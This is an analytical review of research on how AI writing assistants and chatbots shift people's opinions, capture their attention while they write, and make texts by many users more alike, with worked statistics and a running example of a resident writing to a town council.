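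Half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 is an eighth of the range, or 12.5 points out of 100, so inline suggestions had roughly as large an immediate effect as a chatbot arguing openly, though the comparison is loose because the topics and people differed. If the effect of suggestions faded at the same rate as the chatbot's, half a point would shrink to about 0.2 after a month and to less than 0.1 after five to ten months.

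Writing a single essay with an assistant may be fairly harmless, but people who use one at work may see its suggestions every day. Nobody can tell from one short session whether the effects add up or whether people get used to the suggestions and stop reading them. The essays were also unlike much real writing. A person who spends an evening on a letter about their own street has more time and more reason to think than someone paid to write five sentences, and in the 2023 experiment the suggestions had less effect on what slower writers wrote.

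### Why opinions shift

Williams-Ceci, whom Dolan interviewed, says the experiments could not identify the mechanism and offers three candidates: cognitive dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning. These have quite different implications for the options a person considers.

According to cognitive dissonance theory, people find conflict between their actions and opinions unpleasant, and may resolve it by changing the opinion. For example, someone who let an assistant fill their essay with praise for standardized tests would come to like the tests more. The theory predicts a larger change when people feel free to choose what they write, since those who followed instructions can blame the instructions. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories.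 Some wrote an essay against their own view after the researchers stressed that doing so was voluntary, some wrote one without that emphasis, and some wrote a neutral essay.

People who had argued against their own view ended up with different opinions from people who had written the neutral essay, but stressing the freedom to choose made no significant difference. The 1983 experiment that Vaidis and colleagues took as their model had reported a very large effect (d = 2.40) from groups of only ten people. Writing therefore seems to influence opinions, with or without AI, but dissonance is not a convincing explanation.

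Self-perception theory holds that people work out what they think partly from what they do, much as an observer would. A writer with no firm view on fracking might look back at their essay arguing against it and conclude that they oppose it. The theory fits writers' low awareness of the assistant's influence fairly well, because someone who thinks the text is entirely their own will take it as good evidence of their opinion. But it has some of the same trouble as dissonance theory in explaining the result from the 39 laboratories, because an essay written on request should be weaker evidence of what the writer believes.

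In both of these explanations, people adjust their opinion to fit a text, which doesn't imply that they consider fewer options. A writer who weighed six policies on fracking before starting could still list all six afterwards, even though they now rate one differently.

In biased scanning, the change happens earlier. Reading and writing arguments for one side makes them easier to recall, so a person who then searches their memory for reasons finds mostly those. Of the three explanations, this is the most likely to involve a loss of options. It resembles the interference that Alba and Chattopadhyay found with brand names. Bhat and colleagues interviewed people about their writing sessions, and one participant said they "started thinking less about the pros", although suggestions prompted other writers to come up with new ideas or counterarguments. Biased scanning doesn't necessarily reduce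 the total number of arguments a person considers, since they may think of three more on one side and one fewer on the other.

Jakesch and colleagues also consider a simpler possibility, that the suggestions gave people new information, so their opinions shifted because they considered more. They doubt that this fully explains the shift, because participants' texts favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas the effect of new arguments should grow over time. In the chatbot experiments, however, information seems to matter a great deal. The models in the 2026 competition made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers forced a model to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Across human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the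 differences in how far they moved opinions. The number of accurate claims was a poorer predictor.

A person can therefore change their mind after hearing many more considerations than they would have thought of alone. But if all 37 claims support one policy, the person has many new reasons and no new option. A researcher could separate some of these explanations by asking people, after they write, to list the arguments and alternatives that came to mind. If self-perception explains the changed opinion, the list should be much the same. Biased scanning should make it more one-sided, and new information should make it longer.

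### What a rating cannot show

Opinion ratings alone cannot separate these cases. Suppose a person's answer on the 1-to-5 scale depends on the balance of the arguments they have in mind:

rating = 3 + 2 × (F − A) / (F + A)

Here F is the total weight of the arguments for a proposal and A is the total weight of the arguments against it. A person who has only arguments in favour answers 5, and one who has only arguments against answers 1. Someone who thinks of two arguments on each side, all with equal weight, answers 3. The table shows three ways an assistant might affect that person.

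| | For | Against | Arguments considered | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.00 |
| Assistant crowds out an argument against | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3.67 |
| Assistant adds two arguments for | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3.67 |
| Assistant doubles the weight of each argument for | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.67 |

The survey would record the same shift in all three cases, though the person considers fewer arguments in the first, more in the second and the same number in the third.

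The scale measures the options people consider even less directly than the arguments they consider. For example, "yes" to whether people with felony convictions should be able to vote could mean that they never lose the vote, regain it on leaving prison, regain it after parole, or regain it only if a judge allows it. A person who moves from 2 to 4 may have compared all of these or thought of only one. The range of options a person considers can also shrink without any change of opinion, as with the resident who favoured speed bumps throughout.

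An average shift does not show whether a group's opinions became more alike. Williams-Ceci and colleagues write that attitudes "converged towards the AI's position", meaning that they moved closer to it. Suppose four people's ratings are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the assistant argues for 5. If everyone moves up by half a point, they remain as far apart as before. If everyone instead moves a fifth of the way towards 5, their ratings become 1.8, 2.6, 3.4 and 4.2. The average again rises by half a point, but the gap between the highest and the lowest shrinks from 3 to 2.4. Their opinions are now more alike, though the four people could still have four different policies in mind.

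There is also direct evidence that ratings are a poor guide to other outcomes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which chatbots asked people to sign real petitions. In the second, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The correlation between how much the chatbots increased support for a petition and how much they increased signatures was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few points, the experiments could have missed a moderate relationship, but there is clearly no strong one. Supporting a petition and signing it are closely related, certainly more so than supporting a policy and thinking of its alternatives.

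A study of narrowing therefore needs an answer format that allows more than one option. Asking people to divide a budget among several programmes, as a public policy experiment covered later did, partly meets this need, but the researcher still chooses the programmes. Asking people to list options freely would also capture options the researcher had not included.

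## Following how suggestions displace or add ideas during writing

If the resident listed their options after finishing the letter, a researcher could see which options they ended up with, but not that they had been about to think of the traffic lights when the grey text appeared. To find that out, the researcher has to follow the writing as it happens.

Bhat and colleagues had 19 people in the United States and Britain write about social media with an opinionated assistant, in much the same task as in the 2023 experiment, and interviewed each person immediately afterwards. During the interview, a tool replayed the writing session on screen, including the suggestions. The interviewer paused it at certain moments, such as when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the writer had been planning to say and what the suggestion made them think. The replay helps people remember, though someone who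 has finished an essay may still make the process sound tidier than it was. Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 recorded sessions from the 2023 experiment itself.

### Three steps from a pause to a paragraph

In older models of writing, the topic first brings back experiences and knowledge from the writer's memory, and the writer then turns some of them into sentences. The people interviewed also began this way. One thought of friends they had made during the pandemic, and another of how their wife had lost friends in political arguments on social media. When these writers paused, a suggestion appeared a second or two later.

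Bhat and colleagues call the first step attention capture. Writers often pause to work out what to say next, so a suggestion that appears during a pause is likely to interrupt a thought. One participant was planning to write about hobbies and philosophical debates when a sentence along similar lines appeared, and they turned to that instead. Another complained, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence", and started typing fast enough to stop the suggestions from appearing.

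In the second step, the writer decides whether to include the suggestion, mostly by asking whether they agree with it, which is an easy test to pass. One participant had intended to write more about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Two others read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust the assistant, and then began accepting sentences without reading to the end. For the resident, the question "What should the council do?" would become "Do I agree with speed bumps?", and they could sincerely answer yes without returning to the original question.

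The third step is to adapt the suggestion. Writers shortened sentences, replaced "however" with "but", and added examples from their own lives. One deleted "overall" from a sentence saying that social media is good overall, because they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. These changes made the text more personal but usually kept its main idea. Suggestions could still influence writers who rejected them. Two participants disliked what they read and argued against it, so the assistant still supplied the subject.

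Bhat and colleagues call this pattern reactive writing. Participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit any sentence, but they could not control which ideas the assistant suggested. Three of the 19 did not fit the pattern and experienced the assistant mainly as an intrusion. The researchers do not count how many people went through each step, so the interviews are better evidence that reactive writing happens than of how common it is.

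### Time and topics in the recorded sessions

On average, participants with the assistant accepted about 31% of their text from it but saved only about 7.5% of the time, finishing in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. They should have finished much sooner if suggestions only saved typing. A suggestion was on their screen for 109 to 112 of those seconds. Based on how often the control group paused, the researchers calculated that suggestions would have been visible to that group for 72 seconds, and they attribute the difference to people evaluating suggestions. This supports the idea that suggestions capture attention. But some of the extra time may have gone into thinking about a subject that a suggestion raised, which can add ideas.

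To find out what people wrote about, the researchers used a language model to label a sample of the sentences, grouped the labels into 20 topics, and had a newer model assign topics to all the text. They then compared the topics of the suggestions with those of the essays.

| | Whole essay | Text the writer typed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in topic frequency that suggestions account for (R²) | 0.85 | 0.51 |
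| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing on a topic after at least one suggestion about it | 3.97 times higher | 1.65 times higher |

The R² of 0.85 is high, but it comes from just 40 data points, one for each topic in each of the two groups with an assistant. For example, "addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in that group's essays. Part of the match is automatic, because any suggestion people accept becomes part of their essay. The column for text that people typed themselves is therefore a better indication of their thinking.

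Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of writers would mention privacy without seeing a suggestion about it, the odds are 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 3.97 gives a chance of about 50%, and multiplying by 1.65 gives about 29%. If the figures reflect the assistant's influence, suggestions lead a fair number of people to write about a topic in their own words, and many more to include it by accepting suggested text.

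These numbers have two other possible explanations. The suggestions may follow what the writer has already written, since a person who brings up addiction will tend to get suggestions about addiction. The writer and the model may also raise the same popular topic independently. People writing about social media often mention friends and family, and so does a language model that has learned from people's writing. The calculations of words and odds don't account for either possibility, and Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal.

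The comparison between groups is more reliable because the assistants were assigned at random. People with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections than the control group, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. The assistants therefore changed what people wrote about, although it remains uncertain how much effect any single suggestion had.

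Topics this broad can also hide lost options. One of the 20, "online oversight and regulation", would cover an age limit, a duty to remove harmful posts and a proposal to leave everything to the companies.

### The comparison with news media

Bhat and colleagues liken the assistant's influence to agenda-setting, the effect of news coverage on which issues the public considers important. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most. The voters' priorities closely matched the issues the news media emphasized. Bernard Cohen had suggested a few years earlier that the press may often fail to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. An assistant might similarly get the resident to focus on speed bumps without swaying their opinion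 of them.

The comparison is good in this respect, and the correlations are at least compatible with it. Most studies that compare the ranking of issues in the news with the public's ranking find correlations of 0.5 or higher. The corresponding figure for suggestions and the text people typed themselves is about 0.7. But what a person types also influences the assistant's next suggestions, which could inflate that figure. This reverse influence is less of a problem for a single reader of the news, because a newspaper doesn't change its front page in response to what each reader writes.

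Agenda-setting also concerns which issues people rank first, rather than how many they consider. If the news moves crime from fifth place to first, voters may still care about the other four issues. A front page typically shows several issues at once, while the assistant in these sessions offered one continuation at a time. An assistant can both change which ideas come first and reduce how many a writer considers, but evidence that it changes the order doesn't show that it reduces the number.

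### Did the range of topics become narrower?

Bhat and colleagues say that people with an assistant wrote about a narrower set of topics. They base this on a plot of the essays' sentences, which they made by calculating an embedding for each sentence and using a method called t-SNE to arrange the embeddings in two dimensions. Sentences from the group with the critical assistant cluster on the left, those from the group with the favourable assistant cluster on the right, and those from the control group spread across the whole plot.

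This is weak evidence of narrowing. t-SNE is designed to keep similar sentences close together, but it distorts the rest of the space, so the area a group covers doesn't reliably measure its variety. Neither the paper nor its appendix tests the claim with a statistic such as the number of topics per essay, entropy or the mean distance between sentences.

The change in topic frequencies doesn't show whether variety fell either. Suppose one topic accounts for 8% of a group's text and 19 others share the rest equally. The effective number of topics is then 19.8. If an assistant nearly doubles the first topic's share, to 14.5%, the effective number falls to 18.8, a loss of about 5%. If it instead raises a neglected topic from 1% to 5%, the effective number increases from 19.5 to 20. A shift towards the suggested topics can reduce variety a little or increase it, depending on how common those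 topics already were. It would be useful for the researchers to calculate this for the real essays, since they have the data.

If a loss of variety were confirmed, it could be because each assistant had instructions to argue for one side, which may have led its users to write less about the other. Variety would then fall within each group, but one person's essay might still cover more topics than it would have without help. The plot can't be used to check this because it doesn't indicate which sentences belong to the same person.

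### Ideas lost and ideas gained

The interviews contain examples of suggestions both displacing and adding ideas. Besides the participant who began to think less about the pros, another said they would probably have given a different reason why social media is harmful without the suggestions. The assistant seems to have increased the number of ideas that two participants considered. One said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech by themselves, and the other agreed with suggested points that hadn't occurred to them while writing.

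Tallying such remarks can't reliably show whether writers gained more ideas than they lost, because interviews about writing with an assistant are likely to miss more losses than gains. During the replay, a writer can point to a gained idea on the screen, but can recall a lost one only if it had already begun to form. The resident might remember that they were about to mention a camera, but they can't report that they would have thought of the traffic lights 30 seconds later. Estimating what writers would have thought of on their own requires a comparison with people who wrote without an assistant.

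People can also be wrong about where an idea came from. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people propose five solutions to each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then write a sentence about each solution. They did each stage alone for some problems and with an ordinary chatbot for others. A week later, the researchers showed them the solutions and asked who had come up with each one. When people had used the chatbot for the idea but written the sentence alone, their odds of answering correctly were 95% lower than when they had done both alone.

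For example, someone who would correctly identify the source of nine in ten ideas they had produced and written up alone would, with odds 95% lower, be right for about three in ten. Participants also overestimated how accurate their answers were. Reactive writing tends to produce ideas that come from the assistant but that the writer develops in their own words. Bhat and colleagues interviewed people within minutes and had a recording to refer to, which should have prevented much of this confusion. A survey that asks people whether AI has broadened their thinking over the past year has neither safeguard.

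### Earlier experiments with phone keyboards

Researchers had studied smaller versions of these effects before assistants could write whole paragraphs. *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2018) reported an experiment in which 38 people each wrote four restaurant reviews on their phones. The researchers skewed the keyboard's suggested phrases towards praise for two of the reviews and towards criticism for the other two. Other people then rated how much positive and negative content each sentence contained, from 0 to 2. Positive content averaged 1.22 with the favourable phrases and 0.98 with the critical ones.

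The amount of negative content did not differ significantly. This is consistent with reviewers adding praise while keeping their complaints, but the experiment can't establish that because it had no condition without suggestions, and even the phrases skewed towards criticism were slightly positive on average. The change in reviewers' star ratings of the restaurants did not differ significantly between the two kinds of phrase.

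Arnold and colleagues also tested a keyboard they had tried to make unbiased by training it on equal numbers of reviews with each star rating. They compared the phrases it suggested with what reviewers had originally written at the same point. At the start of a sentence, where writers tend to stop and plan, people judged the keyboard's phrase more positive than the reviewer's in 164 of 263 cases. The difference was smaller in the middle of a sentence.

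The same researchers included a condition without suggestions in their next experiment, reported in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020). Each of 109 people wrote captions for 12 photographs. The keyboard always showed three suggested words for four of the captions, showed none for another four, and showed them only when its confidence was high for the remaining four. The researchers then checked whether the keyboard would have suggested each word before the writer typed its first letter. They included the captions written without suggestions so that they could compare the results.

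Captions averaged 6.7 unpredictable words without suggestions and 5.6 when suggestions were always visible. They were also slightly shorter with suggestions, at 13.9 words instead of 14.6. Because the same people wrote with and without suggestions, in an order that varied from person to person, these differences are better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations between topics.

The researchers propose two explanations, which they developed after seeing the results. The first is substitution, where a writer who was going to type "hitter" sees "man" and uses that instead. The second is skipping. A writer is about to type "a green tennis court", but the keyboard suggests "tennis" before they have typed "green", so they accept it and leave out the colour. Something similar could happen with ideas. A resident who was going to ask the council to consult the school and then install speed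 bumps might see "install speed bumps", accept it, and forget about the school.

Omitting an adjective is different from failing to consider an option. Arnold and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to persuasive writing or to texts longer than a sentence. The keyboard's suggestions were also not based on the photograph, so they could not alert the writer to overlooked details in it. A current assistant given a report on traffic in the resident's town could point out things the resident had overlooked, and might add more ideas than it displaces.

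### When the assistant does not take sides

Umarova, Wise and colleagues (2025), in *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation*, studied two assistants that were not instructed to favour a position. Each of 29 college students wrote two articles on subjects such as climate change and gun violence, using charts as source material. For one article, the assistant proposed four next sentences, and for the other, it asked four questions about matters the text had not yet addressed. The researchers expected the sentences to hinder new ideas and the questions to encourage them. Like Bhat and colleagues, they replayed the sessions to the writers and analysed their keystroke logs.

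Students developed somewhat more ideas with the questions, but how they worked made a much bigger difference. Sessions produced the most new ideas when the student and the assistant built on each other's ideas, nearly as many when the student worked fairly independently, and the fewest when most ideas came from the assistant. One student writing about climate change received an awkward suggestion about efficient road networks. They considered what it might mean rather than accepting or rejecting it, then looked into city planning and took the article in that direction. By contrast, two students collected the assistant's questions, sorted them by subject and edited them into prose, which left them with few ideas of their own.

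Some students also steered the assistant. When its suggestions became repetitive, one student started a sentence on a new subject to get suggestions about it, and described this as having "baited the AI". This is nearly the opposite of reactive writing, since the writer chooses the subject and the assistant suggests what to say about it. Others spent a long time polishing the first bland sentences and finished an article without forming a clear opinion.

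The measurements behind these comparisons are rough. Umarova and colleagues took snapshots of each article as it developed and calculated how much each one added to the last:

semantic expansion = 1 − similarity / (|change in number of sentences| + 1)

Two snapshots with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.1 if they have the same number of sentences, but 0.82 if the writer has added four. Added length therefore raises the score a lot, and a student who adds four sentences on one idea can outscore a student who adds a new idea in one sentence. Deleting a paragraph counts as expansion too. The researchers also searched the articles and interviews by hand for new ideas, which makes the overall pattern more believable than the formula alone would.

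The students chose how to work, so differences between kinds of session may partly reflect differences between the students. Someone who already has plenty to say about gun violence is more likely to lead the session and to produce new ideas, whatever the assistant does. The study still gives good reason to doubt that suggested sentences always suppress ideas. But every student wrote with an assistant, so the study doesn't show whether they would have had more ideas alone.

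The slant of the assistant that Bhat and colleagues used may not be the only reason the two studies' results differ. In the study by Umarova and colleagues, suggestions appeared only when the student pressed a key, there were four to choose from, and sessions lasted 30 to 60 minutes rather than about four. Any of these could have protected the students' own ideas. Timing may be especially important. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers spent a week using an assistant that offered help unprompted, and they considered the timing good if the help fitted what they were trying to do at that moment.

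Both studies that replayed sessions to writers used versions of GPT-3, which is now several generations old. Some participants in the study by Bhat and colleagues accepted suggestions because they were well written, and one took the polished style as a sign of expertise. Newer models write better, which could make their suggestions harder to resist, but they can also offer more specific ideas that a writer is less likely to have had already. The choice of social media as a subject probably matters too, because nearly everyone has experience with it. A person writing about an unfamiliar subject, such as groundwater regulation, has fewer ideas for an assistant to interrupt and more to learn from it.

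## Comparing the work of many people who use the same assistant

A resident who knows little about traffic policy can learn from an assistant, but the neighbours may all learn the same things. To test this, researchers compare texts by many people, some of whom wrote with help from the same model. Most of these studies use stories or essays, and their measures of similarity often combine changes that can happen separately. Texts can become more alike in style (phrasing), in ideas (such as plots, topics and arguments) or in options. A hundred letters to the council could share a tone and an argument about children's safety and still ask for five different things.

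### Why a model gives different people similar ideas

Neighbours who think separately about traffic on their street draw on different memories. One might remember nearly being knocked off a bicycle at the junction, and another might have lived in a town that retimed its traffic lights. If they all consult the same model, each may gain ideas, but those new ideas all come from one source.

People can use the same assistant without their proposals becoming more alike. Suppose that, writing letters on their own, 40% of residents would propose speed bumps, 30% a camera and 30% a road closure. If a model suggested the three at the same rates and every resident accepted its first suggestion, the letters would be as varied as before, although many residents would be asking for something other than what they would have proposed themselves. The letters would become more alike if the model's suggestions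 were concentrated on fewer proposals than the residents' own.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, trace this concentration to two stages of training. First, a model learns to predict the most likely continuation of a text, which reinforces patterns that are already common. A perfect predictor would still give rare continuations their proper share, but a low sampling temperature takes some of that share away. Developers then adjust the model to the preferences of a limited number of people who rate its answers. In a common form of this second stage, the ideal result is

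p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here p_old(y) and p_new(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training, r(y) is a score for how much raters tend to like it, and β sets how closely training keeps the model to its earlier behaviour. If r/β is 1 for speed bumps and 0 for the other two proposals, the share of speed bumps rises from 40% to about 64%. If r/β is 2 for speed bumps, it rises to about 83%. When β is small, a slight average preference for speed bumps is enough to cause this, even if the raters don't dislike cameras.

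Residents who use rival assistants may not avoid the problem, because models from different companies also tend to give similar answers to open-ended questions, according to research that Abdulhai and colleagues cite.

### Early experiments with essays and stories

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) tested the second stage of training separately by comparing a basic version of GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on people's feedback. Both models are old now, but few later experiments isolate the cause so well.

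The researchers hired 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 essays on ten questions, such as which things students learn at school matter most. The writers worked alone on a third of the essays, with GPT-3 on a third and with InstructGPT on a third. When using a model, they could press a key to see five possible continuations. They had to do this at least five times per essay but could reject every suggestion. They accepted about 70%, and each model wrote roughly a third of the text in the essays it was used for.

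The researchers had another model summarize each essay as a list of key points, then grouped points that shared enough words in the same order. At one typical cut-off, 94% of the key points were distinct when people wrote alone, 93% when they wrote with GPT-3 and 88% when they wrote with InstructGPT. InstructGPT had the lowest figure at all four cut-offs. People used the two models about equally, so the amount of AI text does not explain the difference. The suggestions themselves explain at least part of it, because InstructGPT's five continuations overlapped with one another nearly twice as much as GPT-3's, even though the researchers had set a high temperature for both.

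The average essay had about seven key points, with no significant difference between the three groups. So variety within each essay seems to have stayed the same while variety across essays fell. However, a model that summarizes essays may list a similar number of points whatever the essay contains.

Padmakumar and He conclude that using a model did not affect what people wrote themselves. This is well supported for phrasing, because they compared the phrasing of that text with essays people wrote alone. For key points, they could only compare people who used one model with people who used the other. That comparison might miss a change that both models caused in which arguments people came up with, as in the interviews about reactive writing. The experiment shows that phrasing and arguments converged, but Padmakumar and He did not count the courses of action people proposed.

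In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) also measured what writers gain. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote without AI, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had been offered AI. Stories by people who could ask for up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than those written without AI, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included suitability for young readers and the chance of publication. Writers who had done poorly on a creativity test gained the most, and the most creative writers gained little.

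The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser used embeddings to score how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group, from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points when writers could get one idea from the AI and by 0.72 when they could get five. Scores for stories written without AI spanned 8.1 points, so the increases are about a tenth of that range. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but writers together produce a narrower range of stories.

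Higher story ratings don't show that each writer considered a wider range of plots, because each person wrote only one story and nobody recorded how many plots they considered first. The AI supplied a starting point rather than finished prose, so the stories probably converged more in ideas than in style, but embeddings of whole stories can't separate the two.

### Two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis by Holzner and colleagues, which averaged the effects found in several studies, found that people working with AI produced more creative ideas than people working alone (g = 0.27), but less diverse ones (g = −0.863). Hedges' g is the effect size d corrected for small samples. If similarity scores followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.863 would make the average text written with AI more similar to the rest than about 81% of the texts written without it.

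This large figure rests on six observations from four studies, with 1,017 participants in total, and the observations vary widely. Without the most extreme one, the effect shrinks to −0.656, which would lower the 81% to 74%. Two observations come from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, which had only one group without AI, so the same people serve as the comparison twice. Another comes from a study that, judging by its title and its list of 60 models, seems to compare stories by people with stories by AI, which wouldn't show how AI help changes what people write.

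The larger meta-analysis, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found a small effect. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same number of studies and effects, reports it as d = 0.334. On a bell curve, the average text written with AI would be more similar to the rest than about 63% of unassisted texts. The d value is positive because it measures how much more alike the texts became, whereas Holzner and colleagues measured diversity, but both meta-analyses found convergence.

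The smaller estimate is the better guide because it draws on 19 studies, which reduces the influence of any one extreme result, and because de Rooij and Biskjaer's method accounts for several effects coming from the same study. The two estimates are also closer than they look, since the 95% confidence interval around the larger one runs from −1.33 to −0.40.

Both numbers depend on how much the scores vary, and neither measures how many proposals a council will lose. Doshi and Hauser's increase of 0.87 points would be an effect size of 0.87 if the stories' scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, but only 0.29 if they had a standard deviation of 3. A "large" effect can therefore be a small change when the texts were already about equally similar to one another.

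De Rooij and Biskjaer define convergence as a loss of diversity in meaning, so their result concerns ideas more than style. They found a stronger effect when the task limited what people could sensibly say than in open-ended tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a brick. A letter about traffic on one street is a fairly limited task, so the effect there may be above average. This is a guess, because nobody in these studies was choosing among policies.

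### What happens as more people adopt the assistant

Most experiments compare a group in which everyone has AI with a group in which nobody does. In a real town, only some of the residents who write to the council will use an assistant. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, studied how group variety changes as that share rises. Their starting point is a formula, which in simpler notation is

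V(x) = (1 − x)² V_H + x² V_A + 2x(1 − x) D

Here x is the share of people who use the assistant. V_H is the average difference between two texts written without it, V_A is the average difference between two texts written with it, and D is the average difference between one text of each kind. If someone picks two texts at random, x² is the chance that both writers used the assistant.

In an invented example, residents without the assistant split evenly among five proposals, and those with it all make the same proposal. If two letters count as different when their proposals differ, V is the chance that two randomly chosen letters differ. The effective number of options at q = 2 is then 1 / (1 − V).

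| Share of residents using the assistant | Effective number if it suggests one of the five proposals | Effective number if it suggests a sixth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When the assistant suggests a proposal that residents already make, the first users barely affect variety, but it has halved by the time half the residents use the assistant. If the suggestion is new, variety rises at first and then falls. So a study that finds no harm while few people use an assistant is poor evidence of what will happen once most people do.

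Nguyen and colleagues collected real texts to measure how steep the decline is. In one part of the study, 450 people proposed explanations for strange events, such as stars disappearing one by one from the night sky. In the other, 1,800 people wrote stories of three to five sentences. To explain the disappearing stars, people working alone suggested that the world is an illusion and its artist is erasing them, that a huge cloud is drifting past, and that aliens are draining the stars' energy. The AI model on its own generated explanations involving a sheet of dark matter that bends the starlight, a sheet of organisms that resemble dark matter and feed on the light, and a living wave of dark matter that wraps each star in a shell. The model's explanations are all more elaborate than the people's, but they are nearly the same idea.

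As the simulated share of AI users rose, the answers generally became better on average and less varied as a group. Variety fell most steeply when users copied the model's answer, and less when they edited the model's draft or had the model finish theirs.

Group variety depended considerably on who supplied the ideas and who wrote the answer. When the model supplied ideas and people wrote the answer, variety was slightly higher than without AI for the explanations and slightly lower for the stories. When people supplied the ideas and the model wrote the answer, variety was lower in both tasks than when the roles were reversed. People's own ideas were not enough to keep the group's work varied by this measure, probably because Nguyen and colleagues used embeddings, which also respond to wording. Some of the measured loss must therefore reflect less varied style, unless the model also changed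 people's ideas while writing them up. For the same reason, the better result when people wrote up the model's ideas does not prove that the ideas stayed varied.

The researchers assigned people to work with or without AI, then mixed the two sets of texts to simulate different levels of adoption. People who choose to use AI might differ from people who don't, so the researchers also ran a smaller study in which participants could accept or decline a newer model's help with the explanations.

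| Help on offer | Share who accepted | Variety observed | Variety predicted by mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50% | 84% | 83% |
| A draft to edit | 53% | 94% | 91% |
| Ideas to write up | 67% | 105% | 104% |

The figures give variety as a percentage of the variety without AI. They are close to the predictions, which is good support for the mixing method on this task. The losses are modest partly because about half the people declined the first two kinds of help. In the main study, using several models that wrote as different characters, instead of a single model, preserved more variety in most settings.

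### Whether edited texts keep their meaning

Sourati and colleagues looked for convergence in published texts, including 318,490 stories from Reddit, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. They scored each text on five measures of complexity, such as how many different words it contains and how far apart related words are in a sentence, and tracked how much the scores varied from month to month.

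In all three collections, the scores became more uniform after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. On Reddit and in the abstracts, a rise in AI-written text helped to predict later falls in variation, but the link was not significant for the news articles. The abstracts were already becoming more uniform before the release, and did so faster afterward. AI is therefore a plausible cause, but not the only one. The scores also measure only a narrow part of style, since two texts can be equally complex and have nothing else in common.

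The researchers then had three models rewrite 1,000 of the older Reddit stories and 1,000 of the older abstracts. They report that rewriting cut the variation in complexity by 21% to 50%, except when one of the models corrected the grammar of the abstracts, which increased it. They also conclude that the texts kept their core content, because 87% of the rewritten texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95 with the original. In addition, four of the researchers compared 20 pairs of stories and rated their similarity 2.97 out of 3 on average.

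A similarity of 0.95 is less reassuring than it sounds, because even texts written independently can score high. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, which also used embeddings from OpenAI, stories by people without AI had an average similarity of about 0.83 to AI story ideas that the writers had never seen. Changing a few words can also reverse a long text's conclusion, yet may barely affect its embedding.

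Abdulhai and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about meaning. When a model corrected the grammar of a student's essay on self-driving cars, it kept the conclusion that America is not ready for them but reversed the comparison of benefits and drawbacks that supported it. Across all the essays, all three models shifted the texts towards support for the cars, while the students' own revisions went in many directions. Comments from a human expert reduced the shift but did not remove it.

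The two studies conflict over whether a light edit is safe, but less than their conclusions suggest. An adventure story can easily keep its plot when it is rewritten, but the same kind of editing can do more damage to an argumentative essay, whose point may depend on a "not" or a "perhaps". Sourati and colleagues mostly tested whether a text was still about the same things, while Abdulhai and colleagues asked whether it still took the same position. Counting how many edits reversed a conclusion in each set of texts would settle much of the disagreement. For the letter to the council, whether the text keeps its position is the more important question, because an edited letter about cut-through traffic could be almost identical to the original but lack the one sentence about retiming the lights.

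Abdulhai and colleagues' other main result concerns essays about money and happiness. The share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher among people who had the chatbot write much of their essay than among people without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of essays were neutral without AI, for example, about 51% would be neutral with heavy use.

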